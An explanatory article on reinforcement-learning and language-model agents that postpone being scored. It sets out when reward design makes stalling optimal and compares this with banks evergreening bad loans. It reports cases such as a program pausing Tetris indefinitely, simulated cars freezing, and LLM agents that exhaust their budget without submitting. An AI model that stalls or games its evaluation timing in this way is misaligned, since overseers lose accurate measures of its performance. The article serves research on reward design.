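# When agents prefer postponing evaluation to facing a bad outcome

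## What does it mean to postpone an evaluation?

An agent postpones its evaluation when it keeps an attempt going to avoid having a bad result counted. A program that searched for good button presses in old Nintendo games did this in Tetris when it paused the game right before the piece that would have lost it, and left it paused. Banks do something similar when they lend a failing borrower the money for its next payment so that the loan never shows up as bad.

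### Episodes, returns and two ways to stop

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot, or a computer with a command line. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. An episode is one attempt, from a fresh start to its end. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

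Rewards arrive at different times, so "more" needs a definition. The usual one is the return, a sum in which a reward counts for less the later it comes:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.99, and suppose that losing a game brings a final reward of −10, received when the episode ends. A loss on the next action contributes −10 to the return, while a loss a hundred steps later contributes −10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about −3.7. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. Saying that an agent "prefers" to wait usually means only that waiting has the higher value, or that the trained policy picks it more often.

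Gymnasium, a widely used free library that connects learning algorithms to environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can stop. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, define termination as a stop that depends on the state reached, typically success or failure at the task, and truncation as a stop because time ran out, though the episode could have continued. Theorists often assume that an agent can act forever, so truncation is mostly a practical matter. In the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the library's maintainers explain that time limits stop an agent from "wandering in circles forever, not doing anything".

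A time limit can be either an ending or a cut-off. According to Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, it counts as an ending if it is part of the task and the agent can see how much time remains. A cut-off comes from outside the task, and the agent does not know about it. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line is an ending, the agent should drive at full speed, even on a course that would crash the car a second later, because the race ends before the crash. If the race stops by cut-off, the agent learns to drive as though the race would continue, which is slower but safer.

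That difference comes from how the algorithm learns. It keeps an estimate V of each state's value and nudges it towards a target:

target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(next state)

The term "terminated" is 1 after an ending and 0 otherwise. No rewards follow an ending, so the formula excludes future rewards. After a cut-off, the algorithm includes its estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Older versions of OpenAI Gym, the library's predecessor, sent a single "done" signal for both cases, and the Farama Foundation describes using that signal in this formula as a common error.

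From this error, an agent learns that running out the clock makes the penalty disappear. Suppose the clock stops the agent in a state ten steps short of a certain loss. The value of that state is −10 × 0.99¹⁰, about −9.0, so the correct target for the last move is about −8.95, but the faulty code gives 0. Correct code fixes this problem, but if the agent can hold off the loss forever, as a pause button allows, the true value of the paused state is also 0.

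### The submit action

A language-model agent is a text-generating model with access to tools. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the loop repeats. The software cannot detect by itself when a bug has been fixed, so designers often give the model a special command for declaring that it has finished.

The standard agent in Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, runs in a loop until the model calls a tool named submit(), according to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*. If the model stops issuing commands, the software sends it a message asking it to continue or submit. By default, the model gets one submission. A designer can allow several, in which case a wrong answer sends the model back to work. Either way, the model has considerable control over when it is evaluated.

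The agent is not the only one that decides when it is evaluated. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* recommends capping time, messages, cost or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing. Whether an agent could benefit from stalling then depends on what happens at the cap. Inspect scores whatever output exists then, nearly always as incorrect. This is forced scoring, meaning that the agent is scored whether or not it has submitted an answer. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), a paper on cutting the cost of agents, uses the same principle for simulated science tasks. An episode stops when the agent calls submit_answer or exceeds 100 calls to the model, and either way it counts as a success only if the simulator's own score has reached the maximum.

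*AOrchestra* (2026) describes a system with a harsher rule, in which a main agent assigns work to sub-agents. The instructions to its bug-fixing sub-agents warn that if they run out of steps without a "finish" command, their work is lost and recorded as a timeout. But they can finish with the status "partial".

An agent can fail to submit its work without trying to avoid evaluation. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents up to 120 commands per turn and an explicit submit command. Without a running count of the commands used, the agents tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing, so the researchers added a count. The agents seem more likely to have lost track of the budget than to have avoided evaluation, because they had nothing to gain by holding back. Their instructions warned that a missing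 file would score zero, and the researchers scored whatever file they found at the end, even if the agent hadn't submitted it.

### How a bank records a bad loan

A bank's balance sheet sets what the bank owns, mostly loans, against where the money came from: deposits and other borrowing, plus capital, the owners' funds. The two totals must always match, as Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013) explain in the Bank of England's *Bank capital and liquidity*. They warn against thinking of capital as something a bank "holds" or "sets aside". Capital is a source of funding, the one that absorbs losses. (The warning is needed: the ECB's *What are non-performing loans (NPLs)?* (2016), an explainer from the European Central Bank, tells readers that a bank must "set aside more capital" when a customer stops paying.)

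A hypothetical bank has loans of 100, deposits of 92 and capital of 8. It lent 10 of the 100 to a builder whose business has collapsed, and it can expect to recover 4. The rest of the bank's business breaks even this year. The bank can record the expected loss now, or it can lend the builder another 0.5 to pay the year's interest.

| | Start of year | Bank records the loss | Bank lends the interest |
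|---|---|---|---|
| Loans on the books | 100 | 94 | 100.5 |
| Deposits | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Capital | 8 | 2 | 8.5 |
| Profit for the year | – | −6 | +0.5 |

In the middle column, the bank makes a provision of 6, which means it deducts 6 from its profits to cover the loss it expects. No cash moves, but the bank now records the loans at 6 less. Deposits have not changed, so capital also falls by 6, from 8 to 2. Regulators act when capital falls below set levels, and a fall this large would certainly get their attention.

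In the last column, the bank evergreens the loan by lending the builder the 0.5, which the builder immediately pays back as interest. The bank reports a profit and looks slightly stronger than before, though the builder now owes 10.5 and is no more able to repay.

Official definitions of a bad loan leave banks some room to postpone evaluation. In its glossary, the ESRB, the European Union's watchdog for risks to the financial system as a whole, classifies a loan as non-performing if a material sum is more than 90 days overdue, or if the borrower is judged unlikely to pay in full unless the bank sells the collateral. The bank can keep payments from becoming overdue by lending the borrower the money for each instalment. The bank's own staff usually make the first judgment about whether the borrower is likely to pay.

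A market price does not correct the bank's figure either, because most loans, unlike shares, do not trade. Under the international accounting standard IFRS 9, a bank that holds a loan to collect the payments carries it at amortised cost, which is roughly the amount still owed, less an allowance for expected losses. For a new loan, this allowance covers only defaults that are possible within the next 12 months, according to *IFRS 9 and expected loss provisioning*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The rules were looser before the 2008 financial crisis. BIS's *The new era of expected credit loss provisioning* (2017) explains that banks used to wait for a "trigger event" that signalled an imminent loss, and now have to provide for expected losses from the day they make the loan. But the bank still estimates those losses itself, so if it expects none on the builder's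 loan, the loan stays on the books at its full 10.

### What the two cases share, and where they part

The bank with the builder's loan and an agent facing a final reward of −10 both know or suspect that the result is bad. Both have some influence over when it is recorded, and both lose more by recording it than by waiting.

All three conditions have to hold. A bank that sincerely expects the builder to recover is making a bet, perhaps a poor one, and an agent that keeps testing its code because the next test might reveal the bug is doing ordinary work. Both can look exactly like postponement from outside. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues), a study of Portuguese banks that kept refinancing firms with no future, lists several motives for such lending, and protecting the bank's own accounts is only one of them. A bank may also want to keep a valuable customer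 relationship, or may expect other lenders to step in. For an agent, "suspects" means only that its estimate of the return from ending now is low or that its own tests are failing.

Postponing an evaluation doesn't require full control over its timing. The bank has supervisors, although they may practise forbearance, which means choosing not to enforce a rule or letting the bank record a loss later. The agent will eventually reach a cut-off.

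The condition about cost depends most on design. With Inspect's default settings, a wrong submission scores as incorrect, and an unfinished attempt nearly always does too. The two outcomes are nearly equal, so an agent with a hopeless answer has no reason either to stall or to stop. If the designer instead deducts 10 for a wrong submission and nothing for a cut-off, the agent does better by waiting. A small penalty for every step the episode continues favors stopping. For the bank, the cost of recording the loss is the difference between capital of 8.5 and capital of 2, shown in the last two columns of the table. Bonfim and colleagues note that banks with little capital have a stronger incentive to keep such losses off their books.

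The comparison between banks and agents breaks down in two places. A bank has owners who can lose their stake, creditors who can take their money elsewhere, and a legal identity that outlives any single loan, so a supervisor can penalize it for the delay itself. Since 2021 the ECB has imposed extra capital requirements on banks that set aside too little for bad loans. Nine banks were subject to one in its 2025 review, with an average add-on of about an eighth of a percentage point. When the policy was new, the ECB promised that banks that kept closing the gap could have the add-on reduced without waiting for the next review. None of this has a direct counterpart for an agent, which owns nothing and whose "penalty" is a number in a training update that has no further effect on it once training is over.

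The other difference is where preferences come from. A bank's owners wanted profit before any regulator wrote a rule, and the rule only changes what it costs to pursue it. In reinforcement learning, the reward function defines the task, and training shapes the policy around whatever the rewards favour. A scoring rule that rewards stalling can therefore tempt an agent that would otherwise have finished, and over many episodes it can also produce an agent that stalls. The designer can change the rule and train the agent again, which no bank supervisor can do. However, this applies to the rule used in training, and not necessarily to the one used in a test. A model that sits an Inspect evaluation does not learn from its score there. Any habits it has about when to submit came from training, where the scoring may have been quite different.

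## When does a reward structure make waiting the best policy?

A simple version of the problem has one position and two actions. An agent's work has failed, and nothing it does will change that. It can end the episode and receive a final reward of −10, or it can wait, which incurs a small penalty c each time and leaves it in the same position. Real tasks are more complicated, but this one can be solved by hand. Results with a named source come from the literature, and the other formulas and figures are arithmetic on this example.

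### A threshold for the running cost

Write L for the size of the penalty, so L = 10, and keep γ at 0.99. Ending now returns −L. Waiting one step and then ending returns −c − γL: the agent pays c straight away, and the penalty arrives a step later, when it counts for 1% less. Waiting wins when

c < (1 − γ)L = 0.1

Discounting works like an interest rate, so an agent can gain by postponing a penalty. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) lists an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ as one interpretation of the discount factor γ. When γ is 0.99, that rate is about 1% per step. Postponing a penalty of 10 by one step then reduces its discounted size by 0.1, so the agent does better by waiting if the penalty for the delay is less than 0.1.

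After waiting one step the agent faces the same choice again, with the same numbers. Ending after n steps instead of immediately changes the return by

(1 − γⁿ) × (L − c/(1 − γ))

The first factor is positive for any n, so the sign depends on the second, which is positive when c is below the same 0.1. A longer wait makes the gain or loss bigger but never changes its sign.

| Running cost c | End now | Wait 1 step, then end | Wait 100 steps, then end | Wait forever |
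|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −9.9 | −3.7 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −10 | −9.95 | −6.8 | −5 |
| 0.1 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.2 | −10 | −10.1 | −16.3 | −20 |

Looking only one step ahead can miss the best stopping rule. UCLA's *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of a text on optimal stopping, gives the standard condition under which this check works. It finds the best rule in "monotone" problems, roughly those where once stopping is better than taking one more step, it stays better. A problem with no time limit must also behave like the limit of problems with longer and longer deadlines. The example in the table meets both conditions, but a small change to the penalty will break the second.

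Discounting can make agents prefer to reach a positive reward sooner. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) proves a general version for final rewards of 0 or 1. If episodes can end early, the discounted objective favours earlier success as well as likelier success. If all episodes have the same length, discounting doesn't change which policy is best. When the final reward is negative, the preference for reaching it sooner becomes a preference for reaching it later.

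So a designer can discourage waiting by moving γ closer to 1 instead of raising c. At c = 0.05, ending is better than waiting once γ exceeds 1 − c/L, or 0.995. Dewanto and Gallagher discuss critical values like this, above which the same policy stays best for every γ up to 1. They report that these values are hard to determine even with full knowledge of the environment's rules, and that learning slows as γ approaches 1.

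The discount factor γ often isn't part of the task. Designers add it to keep sums finite or to make learning easier, and then judge the trained agent on undiscounted totals. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 and a waiting penalty of c = 0.05 per step does best in training by waiting. In a 1,000-step test, it would then accumulate 50 in waiting penalties to avoid a single penalty of 10.

### Running out the clock

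Waiting can pay without any discounting. Set γ = 1, so that the penalty counts in full however late it arrives. An agent that must end eventually should then end now, because each step of waiting adds c to a bill that stays at 10. But suppose a cut-off arrives after H steps and records no score. Running out the clock returns −cH, and waiting wins when

cH < L

With a step penalty of c = 0.05, waiting until the cut-off loses less than taking the −10 if the limit is shorter than 200 steps. At c = 0.2, the limit must be shorter than 50 steps. If the cut-off also brought the −10, as forced scoring does, waiting would only add to the loss. An unscored cut-off can be deliberate, since people who train language models sometimes choose to leave unfinished attempts out of the update (masking).

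Because H is the number of steps remaining, a running cost high enough to make ending the better choice early in an episode may be too low near the step limit. Suppose c = 0.2 and the limit is 1,000 steps. An agent that discovers its failure at step 100 should end the episode, but one that discovers it at step 960 should wait out the last 40 steps, which cost 8 in total, less than the penalty of 10 for ending. On the last step, ending is better only if the running cost is above 10.

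*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small game with the same loophole. The agent starts in a state where staying put earns nothing. It can jump to another state for a reward of 1, but it can't leave that state and loses 1 at every later step until time runs out. In a ten-step game, jumping at the start returns −8, while jumping on the last step returns 1 because the game ends before any penalty. The paper reports similar behavior in a simulated hopping robot rewarded for distance. When the robot's controller received the remaining time as an input, the robot learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the end.

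Discounting has a similar effect to an unscored cut-off. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a standard identity: discounting by γ gives the same expected return as no discounting plus a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, of entering a state with no further rewards. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* explains the discount in one of its games as a 0.1 chance that the agent leaves at any step. At γ = 0.99 the chance is 1%, so the exit comes after 100 steps on average. An agent that waits forever therefore loses c about 100 times and then, in effect, leaves without incurring the penalty. A fixed, unscored cut-off at 100 steps produces the same threshold of 10/100 = 0.1.

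This limits how much the correct treatment of cut-offs can reduce stalling. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes that treatment as standard practice. With c = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, faulty code that omits the cost of waiting after the cut-off assigns a value of −3.2 to running out the clock. Correct code includes that cost and assigns −5, which is still higher than −10, so waiting remains the better choice.

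Standard theory leaves much less room for delay when there is no discounting or cut-off. Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, studies agents trying to reach a destination at the lowest total cost. A "proper" policy gets there in a finite number of steps on average, at finite cost. If any positive cost is added to each step, every other policy has an infinite cost from some starting point where a proper policy would have a finite one, so it can't be the best. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) gets the same effect from a positive minimum cost per step. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) assumes the effect from the start.

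In that setting, a penalty of 0.001 per step is enough to make the agent in the example end the episode. At γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties for waiting forever total 0.1.

### A penalty that nobody collects

Raising the final penalty, an obvious response to stalling, can make waiting the best policy. Suppose a designer sets the running cost at 0.2, which is enough to make ending best when the penalty L is 10. If the designer then raises L to 30, ending now returns −30 while waiting forever still returns −20, so waiting becomes better. The running cost must exceed (1 − γ)L to make ending best, and raising L from 10 to 30 raises that threshold from 0.1 to 0.3.

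A penalty that grows with delay deters waiting only if the agent is going to end at some point. If the penalty grows by 2% a step, faster than discounting shrinks it, and the running cost is zero, then ending after 100 steps returns −26.5, and every finite wait is worse than ending immediately. Never ending still returns 0, so it remains the best policy.

This case breaks the second condition on one-step checks. If the agent must stop by some deadline, it should stop at once, however distant the deadline, but without a deadline it should never stop. An earlier chapter of the UCLA text allows for this by giving "never stop" its own payoff, separate from the payoffs for stopping at each step. Changing only what happens when the agent stops does not change the payoff for never stopping.

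*Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2016) gives a textbook example of the undiscounted version, with a single position where each step of waiting adds a penalty of *a* and ending adds a penalty of *b*. If *a* is positive, ending is best. If *a* is zero and *b* is positive, never ending is best, regardless of *b*'s size. A growing penalty becomes useful only when something other than the agent's own choice can trigger it, such as an inspector who finds the loss and adds a surcharge.

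### Waiting for a recovery

So far the position has been hopeless. Now give the agent a probability p, at each step, of turning it into a gain G, and set γ = 1 again. Waiting one step, and ending if nothing has happened, returns −c + pG − (1 − p)L. That beats −L when

c < p(G + L)

Each step of waiting carries a penalty c and gives the agent a chance p of gaining G instead of losing L, so waiting one more step is worthwhile when c is below p(G + L). Waiting until the recovery comes takes 1/p steps on average and gives the same threshold. With p = 2% and G = L = 10, the threshold is 0.4. If c = 0.2, the agent can expect to lose 10 over 50 steps and then gain 10, for a total of 0 instead of the −10 it would get by not waiting.

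The designer usually wants the agent to keep going, since an agent that drops a repairable program at the first failed test isn't much use. But the agent should also give up at some point, and a per-step penalty c can get the timing right. Suppose there's an even chance that a bug is fixable, and that if it is, each step has a 4% chance of fixing it. Every failed step makes it a little less likely that the bug is fixable. At c = 0.2, carrying on stops being worthwhile when that probability falls below 25%, which happens after 27 failed steps. At c = 0.05, it stops being worthwhile after 67. Checking only whether one more step is worthwhile gives the right stopping point here, because the problem is monotone: the probability only falls while the attempts keep failing.

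Discounting spoils the timing. With γ below 1, the condition becomes

c < (1 − γ)L + γp(G + L)

The second term reflects a real chance of success and shrinks as that chance fades, while the first stays at 0.1 even when no chance is left. At γ = 0.99 and c = 0.05, an agent that should give up after 67 failed steps does best by never ending the episode. For the first 67 steps, an observer couldn't distinguish it from an agent that will give up at that point.

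Even an agent with a real chance of recovery may harm others by waiting. Suppose its faulty program is already in use and does 0.5 of harm to users at each step, which a later fix won't undo. The total loss per step is then 0.7, well above the threshold of 0.4, so the agent should take the program down. But if its reward includes only its own loss of 0.2, it does better by leaving the program running. Subtracting the harm from its reward as it happens would make taking the program down the better choice for the agent too, which is one reason to record losses early.

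A cap on the agent's losses can also make waiting its best policy. Suppose the agent faces a loss of 10, and one more round of work, which adds no loss of its own, has a 10% chance of eliminating that loss and a 90% chance of raising it to 15. The round raises the expected loss from 10 to 13.5. But if the agent's own loss is capped at 10, the round lowers its expected loss to 9, and other people bear the remaining 4.5.

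Limited liability caps the losses of a bank's owners in this way. The owners of the bank that lent to the builder had capital of 8, so they could lose at most 8, and depositors or a deposit insurer would bear the rest. Any floor on a trained agent's score limits its losses in the same way. Even the fixed penalty of 10 is a cap, because an agent that has already failed receives no further penalty for making things worse.

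### When running costs make an agent quit

A running cost high enough to stop pointless waiting can also put an end to useful work. Take a task that needs N steps and then succeeds with probability s, earning G = 10, or fails and earns −10. Quitting at the start also earns −10. The agent does better by working than by quitting when

c < (1 − γ)L + s(G + L) × γᴺ(1 − γ)/(1 − γᴺ)

The upper limit on the per-step penalty is about 0.41 for a 50-step task that is certain to succeed. It drops to 0.13 for a 200-step task, and to 0.106 if that task has only a one-in-five chance of success. Since a penalty below 0.1 makes stalling worthwhile, the penalty for the last task has to fall between 0.1 and 0.106. A single penalty used for tasks of many lengths will probably fall outside the range for some of them.

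In many simulated-robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot loses its balance, with no other consequence. According to *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), an agent penalized at every step may therefore lose less reward by ending the episode as early as it can. The paper's plots for balancing a pendulum show early ending as a false optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. The paper suggests penalizing early endings or giving an "alive bonus" for every step the agent stays up.

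An alive bonus is a negative running cost, so it can make agents stall again. Pardo and colleagues trained agents without discounting or information about the time, and one learned to stand in place and collect the bonus.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the error termination bias when negative rewards push an agent to end an episode, and survival bias when positive rewards push it to continue. Termination bias is most harmful when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. It can help when ending nearly always means success. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) describes deliberately choosing negative rewards for a landing task because the episode generally ended in success.

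Designers can also introduce the bias without noticing. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) warns that always-negative rewards draw an agent back to endings it has already reached, including failures. It also claims that a designer can control this by adding a constant offset to the reward, without changing the best policy. That may not hold when the agent decides how long the episode lasts. In the running example, an offset of −0.1 per step raises the per-step penalty from 0.05 to 0.15, which changes the best policy from waiting forever to ending now. The offset is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if it keeps accruing after the episode ends.

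### What training finds

The thresholds identify the best policy under a set of rewards, but a training algorithm may never find that policy. With γ = 1, c = 0.05 and an unscored cut-off at 100 steps, an agent loses 5 if it waits until the cut-off and 10 if it ends at once. But it loses 10.5 if it waits 10 steps and then ends, and almost 15 if it ends after 99. Waiting is therefore better than ending at once only if the agent reaches the cut-off. An untrained agent that chooses between ending and waiting by coin flip at each step would reach it about once in 10³⁰ attempts. In all other attempts, waiting only adds to the loss, so the agent would almost certainly learn to end at once.

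With γ = 0.99 and no cut-off, the threshold is still 0.1, but learning should go differently because each extra step of waiting slightly improves the return, so the agent can reach endless waiting through small changes. However, the first step adds only 0.05, and random variation in the other rewards of a real task could easily hide that gain.

Even exact methods can miss the best policy. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* shows that when waiting is free and ending is costly, value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates its cost estimates, can't reach the correct value of 0 unless it starts there. In the running example, an initial estimate of 25 falls to 10 and stays there. Policy iteration, which evaluates a policy and then looks for a better action, can also get stuck. If it starts with the policy of ending at once, it may keep that policy because waiting one step and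 then ending also costs 10.

In experiments, trained agents do not always learn the policy that theory predicts. Pardo and colleagues put an agent behind a slow queue of cars, with a fixed time to reach an exit and the option of risky overtaking. Agents that could see the time left learned the best policy, while those that couldn't learned various worse ones, depending on the random seed used in training.

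Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, trained agents in games where an outside observer could end an episode early, and tested a fixed penalty for these interruptions. For agents that had learned to predict the interruptions, the penalty raised the average score in *Space Invaders* from 9.7 to 11.8 and lowered it in *Breakout* from 8.2 to 5.1. These scores exclude the penalty and measure how well the agents played, so they don't show whether the penalty made interruptions rarer.

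Training can also produce stalling that the rewards don't justify. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, tests for a fault in programs that learn a reward function by watching an expert. Many such programs wrongly give every ending a value of zero. The agent then prolongs episodes if the learned rewards for ordinary steps are positive, and cuts them short if those rewards are negative.

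The test for this fault has three states and two versions. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version, so a tester who ran only the −1 version could mistake the bias for skill.

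## Which agents have postponed, and what else could explain it?

Many agents fail to finish tasks, and most of them appear to be putting something off. The rewards make waiting the better choice in only a few cases, and researchers have rarely changed the rewards to see whether the behaviour changes too.

### The paused game of Tetris

Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, tried to automate Nintendo games without programming their rules. The console has 2,048 bytes of working memory, and Murphy assumed that winning always means some of those bytes going up, such as those that store the score, the level number or Mario's position. One program reads a short recording of a person playing and finds lists of bytes that tend to rise. It ranks the bytes in each list like hours, minutes and seconds, so a rise in an earlier byte outweighs a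 fall in a later one. Together, these lists form the objective.

A second program plays the game by searching. It keeps 40 candidate futures, each a sequence of button presses lasting 50 to 800 frames (about 1 to 13 seconds), and tries them in an emulator that can save and restore the game at any point. It plays the ten frames of button presses that lead to the best futures, discards the worst futures and repeats the search. The program adjusts which button sequences it tries most often, but it has no trained policy.

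The program often counted doing nothing as progress, because some bytes count frames or track the position in the music, and they rise whatever the player does. During development the search sometimes settled on futures in which it pressed no buttons at all, and Murphy had to limit how heavily it could favour any one sequence. Pausing probably counted as progress too, because the music byte keeps moving during a pause. The program had the pause button available only because a person has to press it to get through the opening menus.

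In *Bubble Bobble*, on its last life, the program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until its random search found a good continuation. It then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. The pause was useful because it did the program no harm and gave it time to try more possible futures.

The program did worse at *Tetris*. Placing a piece earns a few points, so it stacked pieces badly and never completed a line. It paused just before the piece that would have ended the game, and stayed paused. This fits the definition of postponement because the pause led to no recovery and waiting was better than losing under the program's own objective.

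The cause is less clear than the behaviour. When the program chooses its next ten frames, it counts only the futures in which the objective rises. At that point, a lost game therefore adds nothing but carries no penalty, while a pause adds a little through the counters. The program may have been collecting those small gains, much as a robot with an alive bonus stands still to collect it. Murphy could have tested this by removing the counter bytes and rerunning the game, but the paper reports no such test.

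### Losses pushed past the horizon

Early chess programs behaved in a way that looks similar. They searched a fixed number of moves ahead and then scored the position with a simple formula, mostly by counting pieces. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, gave the name "horizon effect" to the errors that arise from combining such a formula with a rule for ending the search.

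Suppose White's bishop is about to be trapped, and the program looks three half-moves ahead: a move by White, a reply by Black and another move by White. If the bishop retreats at once, Black advances a pawn, and the search finds that the bishop is lost. But White can first push a pawn that Black will capture. The push and capture use up two half-moves, the bishop retreats on the third, and the search stops just before Black's pawn advance. The formula finds no capture that wins the bishop, so it counts the bishop as safe.

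One move later the threat is still there, so the program gives up more material, perhaps by trading a rook for a bishop. Programs have done this for five or six moves in a row and turned a winning position into a hopeless one.

These programs gain nothing by delaying, even by their own scoring. A deeper search would show that White loses the bishop anyway, and a pawn as well. Some programmers extended the search by two half-moves along the line the program was about to choose. This catches a threat one move away but misses slower ones.

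Murphy's program also had a limited search horizon. Mario's death barely changes the console's memory until the game restarts him, so the program could avoid death only if the futures it simulated extended past the restart. But a longer search would not have prevented the *Tetris* pause, because a pause can last forever. Training code that treats a cut-off as an ending is closer to the chess programs, since it assigns a value of zero to everything after the cut-off.

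### Rewards that prolong or shorten an episode

The best-controlled evidence comes from imitation learning, where researchers can reverse the sign of the reward without changing the task. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's. The agent receives a higher reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. If D is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative.

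Both formulas give more reward to more expert-like actions, but the positive one also gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode (survival bias), while the negative one gives it an incentive to end the episode (termination bias).

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* works out when the positive formula makes finishing a bad idea. Suppose an expert action earns 1 and any other action earns 0, and the agent is one step from the goal. Taking that step earns 1 and ends the episode. Alternatively, the agent can step aside for 0, step back for 1, and repeat this forever, which returns

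γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

Looping wins once γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99 it is worth almost 50, against 1 for finishing.

The paper's remedy is a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for expert-like actions and negative for others. Stepping aside now earns −1, so the loop's total return is −1/(1 + γ), or about −0.5, and finishing is better at every discount factor. This calculation assumes that the discriminator is always correct.

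The researchers also trained agents in five small grid worlds. With positive rewards, the agents tended not to complete the task. In one comparison, the researchers fixed D at 0.5, so the reward was the same at every step and contained no information about the expert. With the negative formula, agents still learned to reach the goal in the simpler worlds, because reaching it was the only way to end the episode there.

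Other worlds also had bad exits, such as lava or the wrong door. In those worlds, the negative rewards led to poor policies and neutral rewards did considerably better. Each result averages only three random seeds, but the direction of the effect is consistent with the arithmetic.

The sign can also depend on which implementation a researcher uses. *DERAIL* ran three implementations of GAIL on the +1 and −1 versions of its three-state test. Two of them matched the expert in the +1 version but did worse than random in the −1 version, where the right move is to end at once. The third succeeded only in the −1 version. All three learned from demonstrations by an optimal expert, so the agents that stayed on in the −1 version did the opposite of what they had been shown.

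These experiments leave little doubt that agents lengthen or shorten episodes depending on the reward for each step. They are weaker evidence that agents do this to avoid a bad result, because an agent looping one step from its goal is passing up a success, and none of these comparisons varied a final penalty.

### Cars that stand still

Outside games, a car might postpone a bad outcome by refusing to drive, because a crash would cost it reward. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a simulated car receives a reward equal to its current speed at every step and loses 100 for each collision. The designers set a minimum speed above zero, partly to prevent the car from avoiding collisions by standing still, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would have learned to do that. A parked car would have earned nothing, so parking would have been the better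 choice only for an agent that earned less than 100 in speed rewards between crashes.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that agents driving simulated cars can learn to stay where they are on the road and never head for their goal. The simulator places the cars on road layouts from Waymo's driving data and gives each one 91 steps to reach its goal. The freezing occurs in a setting where a collision brings a penalty but the car can carry on. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

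The paper attributes this behavior to how the agent learns. An untrained agent that drives at random hits a road edge far more often than it reaches its goal, so most of its early experience is negative. Training then makes actions such as accelerating less likely before the agent has learned to steer. The paper recommends more exploration so that the agent has some early successes.

The rewards support that explanation. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 for staying parked. Ignoring discounting, if every drive ends either at the goal or in a single crash, driving is better than parking when it succeeds more than 0.75/1.75 of the time, or about 43%. The best trained agents reached their goals more than 99% of the time, so although parking is better than driving badly, it is far from the best policy available.

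In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend this kind of calculation. An indifference point is the level of risk at which a reward function rates two behaviours as equally good, and a designer can compare it with the risk that people would accept. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found that most of the reward functions failed this check and two others. A bad indifference point can make parking the best policy, and more exploration would then only help the agent find that policy sooner.

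### Language models that keep searching

The most thorough study of postponement in language models so far is *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents two-part factual questions and a small set of paragraphs to search, with eight actions per question, including the final answer. In some runs the search tool failed silently, returning paragraphs from other questions. In others it failed for only the first one, two or three results, so giving up immediately was not always right.

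After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the last result had been useful. The agent never saw this exchange, so the question could not affect what it did next. Every model whose answers they recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time.

The agents rarely stopped on that judgment. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions, and one small model, Qwen3-8B, did so on 1 of 292. Stopping would have helped, because the models could often answer correctly by then. When forced to answer at that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions. When free to continue, it used up its whole budget on 282 of them.

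This looks like postponement, but a wrong answer and a missing answer both scored zero, so guessing couldn't have lowered an agent's score. The agents may not have known this, because the basic prompt didn't include the scoring of missing answers or the limit of eight actions.

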